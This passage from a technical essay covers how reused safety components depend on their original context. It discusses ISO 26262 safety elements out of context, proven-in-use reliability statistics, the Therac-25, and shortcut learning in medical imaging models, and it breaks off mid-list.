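ZVEI calls the conditions in the manual "assumptions of use" and the requirements "assumed safety requirements". In a contract (A, G), the assumptions of use are A. Despite their name, the assumed safety requirements are the guarantees, G, because the supplier assumes only that customers will want them and promises to meet them.

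The integrator derives safety requirements from the real vehicle, compares them with the ones the supplier assumed, and checks that the vehicle satisfies every assumption of use. Both checks are necessary because a chip can operate in exactly the conditions its maker assumed and still not provide what the vehicle needs. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) explains that testing the complete vehicle is also left to the carmaker, because the supplier doesn't have one.

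A safety manual is close to the "declaration of limitation" that the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board asked for, and it goes to the integrator, who knows the vehicle.

If an assumption of use turns out to be false, the integrator has three options:

- **Change the part**, or replace it with another.
- **Change the vehicle** so that the assumption becomes true or unnecessary, for example by adding another safety mechanism.
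- **Show that the difference is harmless**, for example because the vehicle doesn't use the function that the assumption protects.

A part built for many customers also tends to contain functions that a particular vehicle doesn't need. The alignment software on Ariane 5 was one such function. ISO 26262 allows unneeded functions if the integrator can ensure they stay switched off. ZVEI notes that aviation projects remove the code instead, but that this creates a special version of the part, which no longer benefits from the original's use in other projects.

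### A watchdog that reacts too slowly

STMicroelectronics' *Safety Manual for SPC570S family* (2015) describes a microcontroller developed as an SEooC for uses up to ASIL D. The company assumes that the surrounding system can tolerate a chip failure for 10 ms before becoming dangerous, a period the standard calls the fault-tolerant time interval. It describes 10 ms as a conservative rule of thumb, since the real figure depends on the application.

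The chip can detect many of its own faults and signal them on dedicated pins. Except for faults that only software self-tests can find, detection takes at most about 20 microseconds, processing less than 1, and signalling up to 64 in the faster modes, for a total under 0.1 ms. However, some failures, such as a loss of power, can disable both the chip and its self-checks. STMicroelectronics therefore assumes that the system also has an external watchdog, a separate device that monitors a regular signal from the chip. If the signal stops, the watchdog has to put the system into a safe state within the same 10 ms.

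Suppose an integrator uses this chip in a system that can tolerate a failure for 10 ms. The watchdog must receive a signal every 6 ms and needs another 2 ms to cut the power to a motor. If the chip fails just after sending a signal, the watchdog detects the failure almost 6 ms later and the motor loses power within 8 ms, which is within the 10 ms limit.

The integrator then fits the same chip and watchdog to a steering system that becomes dangerous 5 ms after a fault. The chip's own fault signals still arrive in time, leaving about 4.9 ms to act. But if the whole chip fails, the motor could run uncontrolled for up to 8 ms, 3 ms longer than the steering can tolerate.

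The integrator could change the vehicle so that the watchdog expects a signal every 2 ms, which would cut the worst case to 4 ms. This would also affect the software, because STMicroelectronics assumes that the software reads the chip's temperature sensor and checks one of the timers once in every fault-tolerant interval. If these checks take 1 ms of processor time per round, they would use 20% of the processor's time instead of 10% when the interval falls from 10 to 5 ms. The software might then be too slow for its other work, even though its authors had no reason to think about the watchdog.

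Changing the part might mean asking the supplier for a version with a faster, independently powered watchdog in the same package. The integrator might show that the difference is harmless by testing the steering and finding that it can tolerate 9 ms, because the 5 ms figure was estimated for a more powerful motor.

STMicroelectronics requires customers who don't meet an assumption to show that their alternative works about as well, show that the issue is irrelevant to their application, or estimate how much the failure rate rises. Otherwise the failure analysis that comes with the chip is not valid. An estimate lets the integrator decide whether the vehicle still meets its targets despite the increase.

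For another family of microcontrollers, Texas Instruments (2024) lists an external watchdog but leaves its timing and its response to a fault as "System defined". This avoids assuming a figure that may be wrong for many customers. But an explicit 10 ms lets an integrator with a 5 ms system see the conflict by comparing two numbers, whereas without a figure the integrator has to realise that the calculation is needed.

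### Assumptions that are hard to check

The watchdog is one of many entries in the STMicroelectronics manual, which has 61 pages. The statements in its software chapter alone are numbered up to 129. Many concern functions that a given vehicle may not use, so the integrator first has to work out which statements apply. Garlington's objection about Ariane, that reviewers would have had to pick out one precondition from all the others, is relevant here too. ZVEI warns that companies can easily overlook how much work an SEooC leaves to its user.

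Suppliers also differ in how binding they make their assumptions of use. Microchip defines them as conditions that the integrator "shall" verify and fulfil, and specifies that "shall" means binding. STMicroelectronics describes its guidelines as useful but not mandatory and lets the customer judge whether they are suitable. Its rule about alternatives makes the guidelines stricter than this description suggests, but a hurried reader could easily take "not mandatory" as permission to skip an assumption.

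Some of the assumptions are easy to test. For example, software can read a register to confirm that the chip's two processor cores are checking each other. Others are much harder to test, such as STMicroelectronics' assumption that measures elsewhere in the system catch at least 99% of the cases in which all the external devices reset together by mistake. An integrator can support such a figure with analysis and by deliberately causing faults, but can't measure it directly on the finished vehicle.

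Assumptions about how people will use the vehicle cannot be confirmed before the sale. STMicroelectronics assumes 20,000 hours of operation over 20 years, which is less than three hours a day, and at most 12 hours between restarts. This is reasonable for a family car. A robotaxi that runs for 16 hours a day would reach 20,000 hours in less than three and a half years. It would also exceed the 12-hour limit unless it restarted during its shift. The system may check its safety mechanisms only once between restarts, so a broken one could go unnoticed for longer. An integrator who compared only the wiring and software of the two vehicles would miss both problems.

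A vague assumption can also make it unclear who has to deal with it. Schneider, Brandstaetter and colleagues found that this ambiguity made it difficult to allocate responsibility along the chain from chip supplier to carmaker (*Safety Element out of Context*, 2012). Nouri and Warmuth surveyed industry about its experience with safety elements out of context (*An Industry-Based Survey on Development and Integration of Safety Element*, 2023) because knowledge of good practice was still limited, even though the standard recommends the approach.

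### One lifting arm controller in two machines

ISO 26262 requires suppliers to state their assumptions and integrators to validate them, but gives little detail on how. In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues propose writing the assumptions as contracts and attaching supporting evidence to each contract. Strong contracts contain the assumptions that every vehicle has to meet, and weak contracts add assumptions for behaviour that only some vehicles need.

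They tried this on software that moves the lifting arm of a wheel loader to a preset position. Before choosing a machine, they identified two hazards the software could contribute to. The arm might move when it shouldn't, or a hydraulic leak might go unnoticed and spray a flammable mist onto a hot surface. From these they derived six safety requirements, all at ASIL A or B, and wrote three strong and three weak contracts. They then reused the software in two machines from the same product line.

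| | Giant loader | Small loader |
|---|---|---|
| Place of work | closed construction sites | often outside construction sites |
| Time to raise a fully loaded arm | about 10 s | about 5 s |
| Speed above which positioning switches off | 20 km/h | 10 km/h |
| Time limit the contract allows | about 10 to 12 s | about 5 to 6 s |
| Is stopping accuracy a safety matter? | no | yes |

The time limit comes from a strong contract. If the arm takes much longer than normal to reach its position, it may be leaking, so a timer switches the positioning off. The contract assumes that the integrator sets this timer to between 1 and 1.2 times the arm's own maximum raising time. An integrator who copied a 12-second limit from the giant loader to the small one would violate this assumption, and a leak could continue for several seconds longer than necessary.

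A weak contract guarantees that the arm stops within 0.04 radians (about 2.3 degrees) of the preset position. The angle sensor may contribute up to 0.02 radians of error, the mechanism that moves the arm 0.01 and the software's command 0.01, which leaves no room for an error in the stored position. The small loader meets the contract's assumptions with a better angle sensor and a code that detects accidental changes to the stored position. The giant loader doesn't meet them and doesn't need to, because it works in a controlled area on tasks that don't require high precision.

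The researchers then used the satisfied contracts to generate part of the safety argument for each machine semi-automatically. The argument for the small loader covers all six requirements. The one for the giant loader omits stopping accuracy and the requirement for a time limit, and Šljivo and colleagues don't explain the second omission. The case shows that the same part can need different safety arguments in two similar machines, and that contracts help select the evidence relevant to each. It doesn't show how much work the method saves, and people still had to match the assumed requirements to the real ones.

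In one of the strong contracts, the assumption also cancels part of the guarantee. The contract is meant to ensure that the software switches the positioning off if an input is out of range, such as an impossible reading from the angle sensor. But it assumes that all the inputs are in range, so it gives no protection against an impossible angle, speed or stored position. It still works for the control lever, because moving the lever switches the positioning off even when the lever's signal is within the assumed range. To repair the contract, the researchers would need to remove the ranges from the assumption and keep them in the guarantee.

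### Can a trained model be a safety element out of context?

A trained model, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians, could in principle be developed as an SEooC. A supplier could assume a use, train and test the model for it, and list the assumptions in a safety manual. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) found that the standard did not address the special characteristics of machine-learned software. It recommended allowing machine learning only in individual components and not for a system's whole path from sensors to controls, a restriction that would fit the SEooC approach well.

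ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. Part 10 explicitly excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. A detector can miss a pedestrian in an unusual pose even when its hardware is sound and its software runs as built. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts and extends both standards for artificial intelligence in vehicles. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the focus shifts from how engineers implement a component to the data and tools they use to produce it. But ISO/PAS 8800 relies on someone having already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component, such as a maximum error rate. The paper argues that no such translation exists for level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself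 but the driver has to take over on request.

This gap would affect an SEooC supplier more than most, because the supplier has no vehicle from which to derive a target. It could assume a target, for instance that missing 2% of pedestrians in a single camera image is acceptable because other images and sensors will catch them. The integrator would then need the missing translation to check that 2% is low enough for the real vehicle.

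An error rate also depends on how often each kind of situation occurs. Suppose the detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 6% by night. If 10% of the pedestrians in the supplier's test data appear at night, the overall rate is 1.5%, which meets the 2% target. In a fleet that encounters half its pedestrians at night, the rate is 3.5%. If the safety manual permits driving by day and by night, no single journey breaks an assumption of use. Stating an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a system is meant to operate, would reveal the problem only if the supplier also stated the proportions of day and night encounters.

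The three options for a failed assumption remain, but two are harder for a model than for a chip. Changing the model usually means retraining it, which can alter its behaviour where the old version worked well, so the supplier would have to repeat tests the model had already passed. To show that a difference is harmless, a chip's maker can estimate the effect of a missing watchdog from the known ways the chip fails, whereas the integrator of a detector will probably need new data from the new context. Changing the vehicle may therefore be the most practical choice, for example by adding a radar or switching the function off at night.

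The next edition of ISO 26262 is still in draft. A 12-week ballot on ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2026) opened on 14 October 2026 and should end in early January 2027. ISO (2026) opened a ballot the same day on the draft of Part 8, which covers qualifying existing software and giving credit for a record of past use. In January 2024, UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted publication in 2027 and listed artificial intelligence among the topics that needed updates. But the draft of Part 10 still excludes nominal performance, so the supplier of a trained detector would have to turn to ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 for cases where the detector works as built and still misses someone.

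## Relying on a record of past use

Many components come without a safety manual or any other contract. Their makers may have kept few records, or never expected anyone to rely on the component for safety. The integrator may still know that it has worked for years in other systems. Standards offer two ways to reuse such a component. A proven-in-use argument treats a long record without relevant failures as evidence that the component is dependable. Under the other approach, makers of medical devices accept software of unknown provenance (SOUP) without crediting its record, but have to manage the risk that it will fail.

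### What the standards ask for

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) states that a proven-in-use argument under IEC 61508, the general safety standard, needs exactly the same software binary and chip as in the record, and a long history of use, such as a year or more. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, points out that the standard is less strict about the new use, which only has to be "sufficiently similar" to the old one. The railway standard EN 50129 is more specific. For its two highest safety levels, it recommends a million hours of operation, at least two years' experience with different equipment, and documentation of even minor changes, according to Schäbe and Braband (2015) in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*.

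ISO 26262 covers the argument from past use in clause 14 of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (ISO, 2018). The component may come from another car model, another safety-related industry or a general catalogue. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the limit for ASIL D as one incident in a billion hours.

Both standards are under revision, but the 2018 edition of Part 8 and the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 still apply. Voting on a new Part 7 of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026. IEC (2026) lists new wording, explanations and examples for Annex D, which covers proven in use.

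IEC 62304 (2006, amended 2015), the standard for medical device software, counts two sorts of software as SOUP (software of unknown provenance): generally available software not developed for medical devices, such as a commercial operating system, and older software without adequate development records. Except in the lowest of three safety classes, the device's maker has to specify what it needs the SOUP to do and what hardware and software the SOUP needs to run. In effect, the maker writes the contract that the software's developer didn't supply. The maker also has to identify the exact version, check any published list of known bugs for ones that could contribute to a hazard, and plan for upgrades and patches.

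A clean record doesn't lower the software's safety class. When choosing the class, the maker has to assume that the software will fail and consider the harm that would follow. The maker can lower the class by adding protection outside the software, such as a hardware interlock.

### How many hours are enough

Suppose a component fails at random moments, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). If the true rate is λ or higher, a clean record of T hours has at most that chance of occurring. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, the integrator needs a record long enough to make this chance 5%:

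- e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3.0/λ.
- For 99% confidence, e^(−λT) = 0.01, so T = ln(100)/λ ≈ 4.6/λ.

For a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years of continuous running, this gives 300,000 hours at 95% confidence and 460,000 at 99%. A hundred units running together would accumulate 300,000 hours in about four months. For 10⁻⁹ per hour, 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours, which a thousand units would need more than 340 years to accumulate.

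IEC 61508 groups safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The lowest, SIL 1, covers dangerous failure rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour, and sources differ on which end of that range a record has to support. Ladkin uses the upper end and so requires 300,000 or 460,000 hours, although he labels these 90% and 95% confidence instead of 95% and 99%. The Annex D table reproduced in Daniels and Tudor's *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022) uses the lower end and so requires 3 million hours at 95%. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* suggests a reason for the stricter figure: a component is only one part of a safety function, so it is allowed only a tenth of the whole function's failures.

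Civil airliner systems are commonly required to have a catastrophic failure rate of no more than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that this isn't absurdly strict, because a system that just meets it still has about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. But they also conclude that nobody can demonstrate that a system meets the requirement before it enters service.

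Their argument is Bayesian, meaning that it updates an observer's prior belief with evidence. If an observer starts with no view about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). The chance of another t₀ hours without a failure is therefore only 50%, so the observer needs to have seen a billion failure-free hours for there to be an even chance of a billion more.

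A strong prior belief could reduce the hours needed, but the observer needs grounds for it. If all ten earlier products of a development method succeeded, and the observer had no prior view of the method, the chance that the eleventh will also succeed is 11/12. That is far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that better statistical methods would help much, because the problem is a shortage of evidence.

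A large fleet can eventually provide that evidence. A million cars driven for an hour a day would accumulate 3 billion hours in just over eight years. But the software would have to stay the same throughout, and someone would have to notice every failure.

### Failures that nobody counted

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave massive overdoses to at least six patients between 1985 and 1987, and some of them died. Its makers had reused software from earlier machines, including the Therac-20. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety, and Clark Turner investigated the accidents and reported in 1993 that the Therac-20 had independent hardware interlocks that prevented the beam from operating when the machine was set up wrongly. The designers of the Therac-25 left out many of these interlocks and relied on software checks instead.

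After the accidents, a physicist in Chicago found that the Therac-20 contained one of the same software faults. When new students entered data in unusual ways, fuses blew and breakers tripped, but no patient received an overdose. To users, this looked like a hardware nuisance. The software depended on the context assumption that hardware interlocks would stop the beam, but its makers had not carried those interlocks over to the Therac-25. The Therac-20's safety record was therefore evidence only for the software and interlocks together.

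The Therac-25's own record was too short to support even a SIL 1 claim, for which Schäbe and Braband require 300,000 hours of operation. They estimate that it had delivered about 50,000 treatments without incident before the first overdose in June 1985. They count each treatment as an hour, although it takes only minutes, and the total is still only a sixth of the hours required.

One of the faults appeared only if the operator typed a particular sequence of keys within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so the fault became more likely as they gained experience. Their use of the machine changed even though nobody had moved or altered it.

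### Software that has to stay the same

A record of past use applies to only one version of a component. Schäbe and Braband conclude that a component usually has to count as a different one after a bug fix. This is because, as Littlewood (2000) explains in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, a bad fix can do unlimited harm, and the history before it contains no information about that harm. The cautious approach is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the hours of use since the last fix.

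This can penalise careful suppliers. Ladkin imagines a firm that fixes a fault in its temperature sensor, verifies the new version thoroughly and then records half a million hours without a failure. A customer asks for SIL 2, which by Ladkin's figures requires at least 3 million such hours, so the firm has to say no. A competitor with much poorer records wins the order by following the standard's development procedures and not mentioning statistics.

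The rule is especially awkward for learned components. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* warns that the conditions for a proven-in-use argument can prevent a supplier from improving a model quickly through retraining or moving it to new chips. A supplier who retrains a pedestrian detector every month would never have more than a month's record of use for any version.

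### A use that has to stay the same

The record also has to come from a use with the same operational profile, which is how often each kind of input or situation occurs. Earlier in Ladkin's story, 100 of the sensors have run for over half a million hours without failing. The air around them is normally about 100 °C but occasionally reaches 500 °C when something goes wrong. The plant then shuts down, and the sensor's software restarts.

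A new customer's plant reaches those extreme conditions for a few hours every day. This is within the sensor's specification, so an assessor accepts the new use as sufficiently similar. But the firm has fitted new support chips, which report more errors in such conditions. When four errors arrive together for the third time without a restart, the error log overflows and the software stops. This happens about every two weeks, while SIL 1 allows about one such failure in 11 years. The old record contains almost no evidence about long periods in the extreme part of the specified range.

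How long software has been running can matter too. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that handles 29 February incorrectly. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day. They also object to adding up hours from different copies, because a million copies that each run for one hour provide no evidence that any copy can run for two.

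Schäbe and Braband defend the assumption of a constant failure rate with a mathematical result. If a program has many faults, and random events in a stable environment trigger each one rarely and independently of the others, the program as a whole will fail at a nearly constant rate. The leap-day fault doesn't meet these conditions, because the calendar triggers it. An integrator could catch it by testing that date, but only if they think to do so.

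### When rare demands become common

Suppose a shutdown system has responded correctly to 30,000 demands. With 95% confidence, its chance of failing on a demand is below 3.0/30,000, or 0.01%. Only 30 of those demands (0.1%) were of a rare kind. The integrator now wants to use the system where 10% of demands are of that kind.

Thirty successes are weak evidence about the rare kind of demand. The system could fail on as many as 3.0/30, or 10%, of such demands and still have a 5% chance of producing this record. In the old use, that would add 0.1% × 10% = 0.01% to the overall chance of failure, which equals the original bound. In the new use, it would add 10% × 10% = 1%, so the worst-case bound is a hundred times higher even though the system has not changed.

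*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives the general rule. If nᵢ is the number of past demands of kind i and pᵢ is that kind's share of future demands, the 95% bound is about 3.0 times the largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ. The bound therefore grows by the same factor as the share that has grown most. Discarding past demands until the rest match the new mix gives the same bound. In the example, this keeps all 30 rare demands but only 270 of the others, so the record shrinks from 30,000 demands to 300.

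The integrator can avoid much of the increase in the bound by adding tests of the rare kind of demand. In one of Bishop and Povyakalo's examples, 3,000 successful tests included only six of the rarest kind. When that kind's share of demands rose from 0.2% to 10.2%, the bound rose about 40-fold. Adding 300 tests of that kind, 10% more tests overall, reduced the increase to a factor of 2.2. But the integrator must know which kinds of demand exist and have recorded how often each occurred.

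Bishop (2002) had earlier addressed the problem in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* by counting how often each section of code runs. The method starts by bounding the risk from a single fault. A fault that causes frequent failures will probably appear during testing, and one that causes very rare failures will do little harm afterwards. The chance that a given fault stays hidden for T tests and then causes a failure on the next is therefore at most 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. For a program with N faults, the bound is N/(eT).

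To adjust this bound for a new use, Bishop divides each stretch's new execution rate by its old rate, then averages the ratios, giving longer stretches more weight. In a program of three equally long stretches, one might run in every test, one in 99% of tests and one in 1%. If the last two each run half the time in the new use, the bound rises by a factor of about 17, almost entirely because of the stretch that rarely ran in testing.

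Bishop tried this on a program that decides when to shut down a reactor. The bound from tests concentrated on central input values rose 346-fold when the inputs moved to the extremes, while the bound from tests spread evenly over the whole range rose by at most 21% in the changes Bishop tried. Bishop also measured the failure rates of 12 known faults in the program, and they stayed within the adjusted bounds.

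The method assumes that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often its code runs, which isn't always true. The conversion that failed on Ariane 5 had run regularly on Ariane 4 with smaller numbers, so counting executions would have given little warning.

A later approach, conservative Bayesian inference, combines a failure-free record with the probability that the software has no faults at all. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that an aircraft's software has no faults and has seen 1,000 flights without a failure. Even under the least favourable assumption about how often faulty software would fail, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free flights is at least 97%, and the chance of another 10,000 is about 93%. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that an aircraft type can enter service on this basis. Test flights would justify the first six months with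 a small fleet, and those months would justify the next six with a larger one.

This reasoning helps less with a poorly documented part, because the 90% figure has to come from evidence about how the developers built and checked the software, and SOUP often lacks that evidence. The probability of having no faults also carries over to a new context only if the developers' idea of correct behaviour covered that context.

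### Does any change void the record?

In June 2013, Ladkin's sensor example prompted an argument on a mailing list for safety engineers. Leveson (2013), in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, argued that any change in the software, the hardware, the controlled system or the environment "invalidates all previous experience unless one can prove" that it won't lead to an accident. She did not accept a statistical argument as proof. She wrote that all the use of the navigation software on Ariane 4 meant nothing for Ariane 5.

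In a message that Bishop (2013) quoted in full, Ladkin replied that Ariane 5 does not disprove the statistical method, because applying the old rocket's record to the new one broke one of the method's main conditions. The inputs on the two rockets did not even overlap. Ladkin agreed that the method's conditions mostly make it impractical for real software, but maintained that where they hold, a record can justify a stated level of confidence.

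Bishop's position was between the two. In one message, Bishop (2013) wrote that it is hard to show that two environments are the same, and unclear whether anything can be claimed when they differ. A day later he pointed to his 2002 method. Under its assumptions, a radically different use can massively increase failures, but the result can be insensitive to such changes if tests cover all the code evenly. Ordinary operation doesn't cover the code that evenly, though he noted that experience from several different uses comes closer.

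Leveson and Ladkin disagree less about reuse than it sounds. Neither would have accepted the Ariane 4 record as evidence for Ariane 5, and Ladkin gave an example to warn against the standard's phrase "sufficiently similar". Leveson's rule goes too far if it means a record is worthless after any change. When the profile changes in a known way, Bishop and Povyakalo's calculation shows how much of the evidence remains. But the calculation can't help with a kind of demand that never occurred before, and Leveson seems right to require a separate proof in that case.

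Leveson's other objection, which applies even when the environment stays the same, is that the usual statistics assume inputs trigger faults at random. She cited NASA data from real aircraft in which errors came in bursts, apparently when a flight path stayed near a boundary in the software's logic. She also recalled a study of a widely used operating system in which failing hardware behaved strangely before it stopped and overwhelmed the software's error handling. If failures come in bursts of ten, the integrator needs ten times as many failure-free hours for the same bound on the average failure rate.

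### Asking less of the reused part

An integrator can also design the system so that it doesn't need an extremely reliable part. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also need separate safety mechanisms.

The statistician Bev Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby analysed a system with a complex main channel and a backup that can bring it to a safe state. The backup is so simple that it may have no faults. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that the chance of both channels failing is at most the chance that the main channel fails multiplied by the chance that the backup has any faults. If each is 1 in 1,000, the product is 1 in a million. The assessor adds the chance of a common cause, such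 as a misunderstood requirement, that defeats both channels. If that chance is 1 in 100,000, the total is about 1.1 in 100,000.

A backup like this would also help with the shutdown system whose bound rose from 0.01% to 1%. Even if the integrator assumes a 1% chance that the main channel fails, a backup with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect reduces the total chance of failure to about 2 in 100,000, including the common cause. The Therac-20's interlocks gave its software similar protection, and anyone reusing that software without them needed new evidence that it could prevent an overdose by itself.

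## How trained models come to depend on their training context

Developers usually set aside some of their data before training a model, then report how often the trained model is right on these held-out examples. Like any performance record, this accuracy figure applies only to the mix of cases it was measured on.

Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the training data, so the model can learn to rely on any cue that helps, even one that has nothing to do with the task. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many failures of neural networks come from relying on such shortcuts. A model that relies on a shortcut has a context assumption, namely that the cue will keep predicting the right answer. Its developers usually can't document this assumption because they don't know about it.

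### A mark in the corner of the image

Suppose a hospital has two X-ray machines, one of which leaves a small mark in the corner of every image. Staff mostly use that machine for the sickest patients, so in 95% of images the mark is present if the patient has the disease and absent if the patient doesn't. A second hospital has the same two machines but assigns patients at random, so this is true of only 50% of its images.

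Developers train three models on images from the first hospital. One relies only on the anatomy and is right 90% of the time at either hospital. Another relies only on the mark. The third uses both and is right on 98% of images where the mark agrees with the diagnosis and 60% where it doesn't.

| Model relies on | Held-out accuracy, first hospital | Accuracy, second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy only | 90% | 90% |
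| Mark only | 95% | 50% |
| Both | 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% ≈ 96% | 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 60% = 79% |

Anyone who chooses by held-out accuracy will pick the third model, and the model that would do best at the second hospital ranks last on that measure. More images from the first hospital wouldn't change the ranking, because the mark would agree with the diagnosis in 95% of those too. A contract that guaranteed 96% accuracy would have to assume that the mark agrees with the diagnosis at least 95% of the time, and the developers could state that assumption only if they had noticed the mark.

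Geirhos and colleagues produced the same effect with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. A simple network correctly classified new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing when position no longer matched shape. It had learned the positions, although a rule based on shape would also have fitted the training pictures. The network's design also mattered, since a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, could not have taken this shortcut.

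### Early studies in hospitals

The best-known early evidence comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai. They then measured its AUC, the chance that it scores a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The network's AUC was 0.931 for new patients from the same two systems, but 0.815 for patients from a third system in Indiana.

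In the training data, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. A network could also identify either hospital from the X-ray more than 99.9% of the time.

When the researchers tested the pneumonia model within one hospital at a time, so that identifying the hospital could not help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The model therefore did no worse in Indiana than within either training hospital, and the 0.931 was the misleading figure. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the true AUC there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. To check the explanation, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. Making pneumonia about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other improved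 the results for new patients from those hospitals, but not for patients in Indiana.

During the pandemic, several teams reported that their systems accurately detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined such systems in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Using techniques for explaining neural networks, they found that the systems relied on confounding factors rather than signs of the disease.

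### Equal scores, different models

The mark in the example predicts the diagnosis better than the anatomy does, so training will always favour it. If the mark instead agreed with the diagnosis in only 90% of images, the anatomy-only and mark-only models would both have a held-out accuracy of 90%, and training could produce either. At the second hospital, the anatomy-only model would still be right 90% of the time, while the mark-only model would be right 50% of the time.

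D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model whose two unknowns are the transmission rate β and the number of days D that people stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1. But about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak with the first pair, compared with about 1.5% with the second.

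The researchers then trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the starting values. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

Ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. The evidence was weaker for ten copies of a skin-condition model, which varied more than chance would easily explain on only one of the four skin types checked (p = 0.03).

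D'Amour and colleagues describe a held-out test as a contract about average performance on future data from the same source. An integrator can extend that contract by testing the model in a new context, but the extension covers only the tested copy. If the supplier retrains the model with the same code and data, the new copy may have the same held-out accuracy and still behave differently in the new context.

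### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Shortcuts matter more for recombination when many systems share one learned component. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks. In pathology, it typically converts a tissue image into a list of numbers called an embedding, which a smaller model then uses for a task such as detecting a tumour. Tissue images also carry traces of the laboratory's stains and scanner. *HERO* (2026), which presents one such foundation model, warns that any downstream model inherits any hospital or scanner information in the embeddings.

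The embeddings of pathology foundation models usually reveal which hospital a sample came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) evaluated ten models, and *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the hospital could be predicted from the embeddings of all but one with 93% to 99% accuracy. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) introduced a public benchmark, PathoROB. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, the 20 models in that study had robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877, and none was fully robust. Standardizing the stain colours and correcting the embeddings, even in combination, did not eliminate the loss of performance between hospitals. Analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes a model that classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because it came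 from a hospital that had sent almost only healthy samples.

The recent evidence on chest X-rays is less clear. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so a drain in the image often means that someone has already made the diagnosis. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, cite an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. They made the same comparison for MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and reports, by fitting simple classifiers to its internal values, and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. They interpret how the classifiers' confidence changed through the network's layers as a sign of shortcuts, but this evidence is weak because the gap is so small and the drain labels are unreliable.

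Multimodal models, which take both images and text, can also use traces of a doctor's earlier judgement. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, looked for the visual concepts that affect how such a model classifies skin lesions. Their method has three steps:

1. A separate model rates how strongly each image shows each of about 20,000 words.
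2. For each word, the researchers find a direction in the target model's internal values that tracks those ratings.
3. They calculate how much a small shift in that direction would change the model's score for "malignant".

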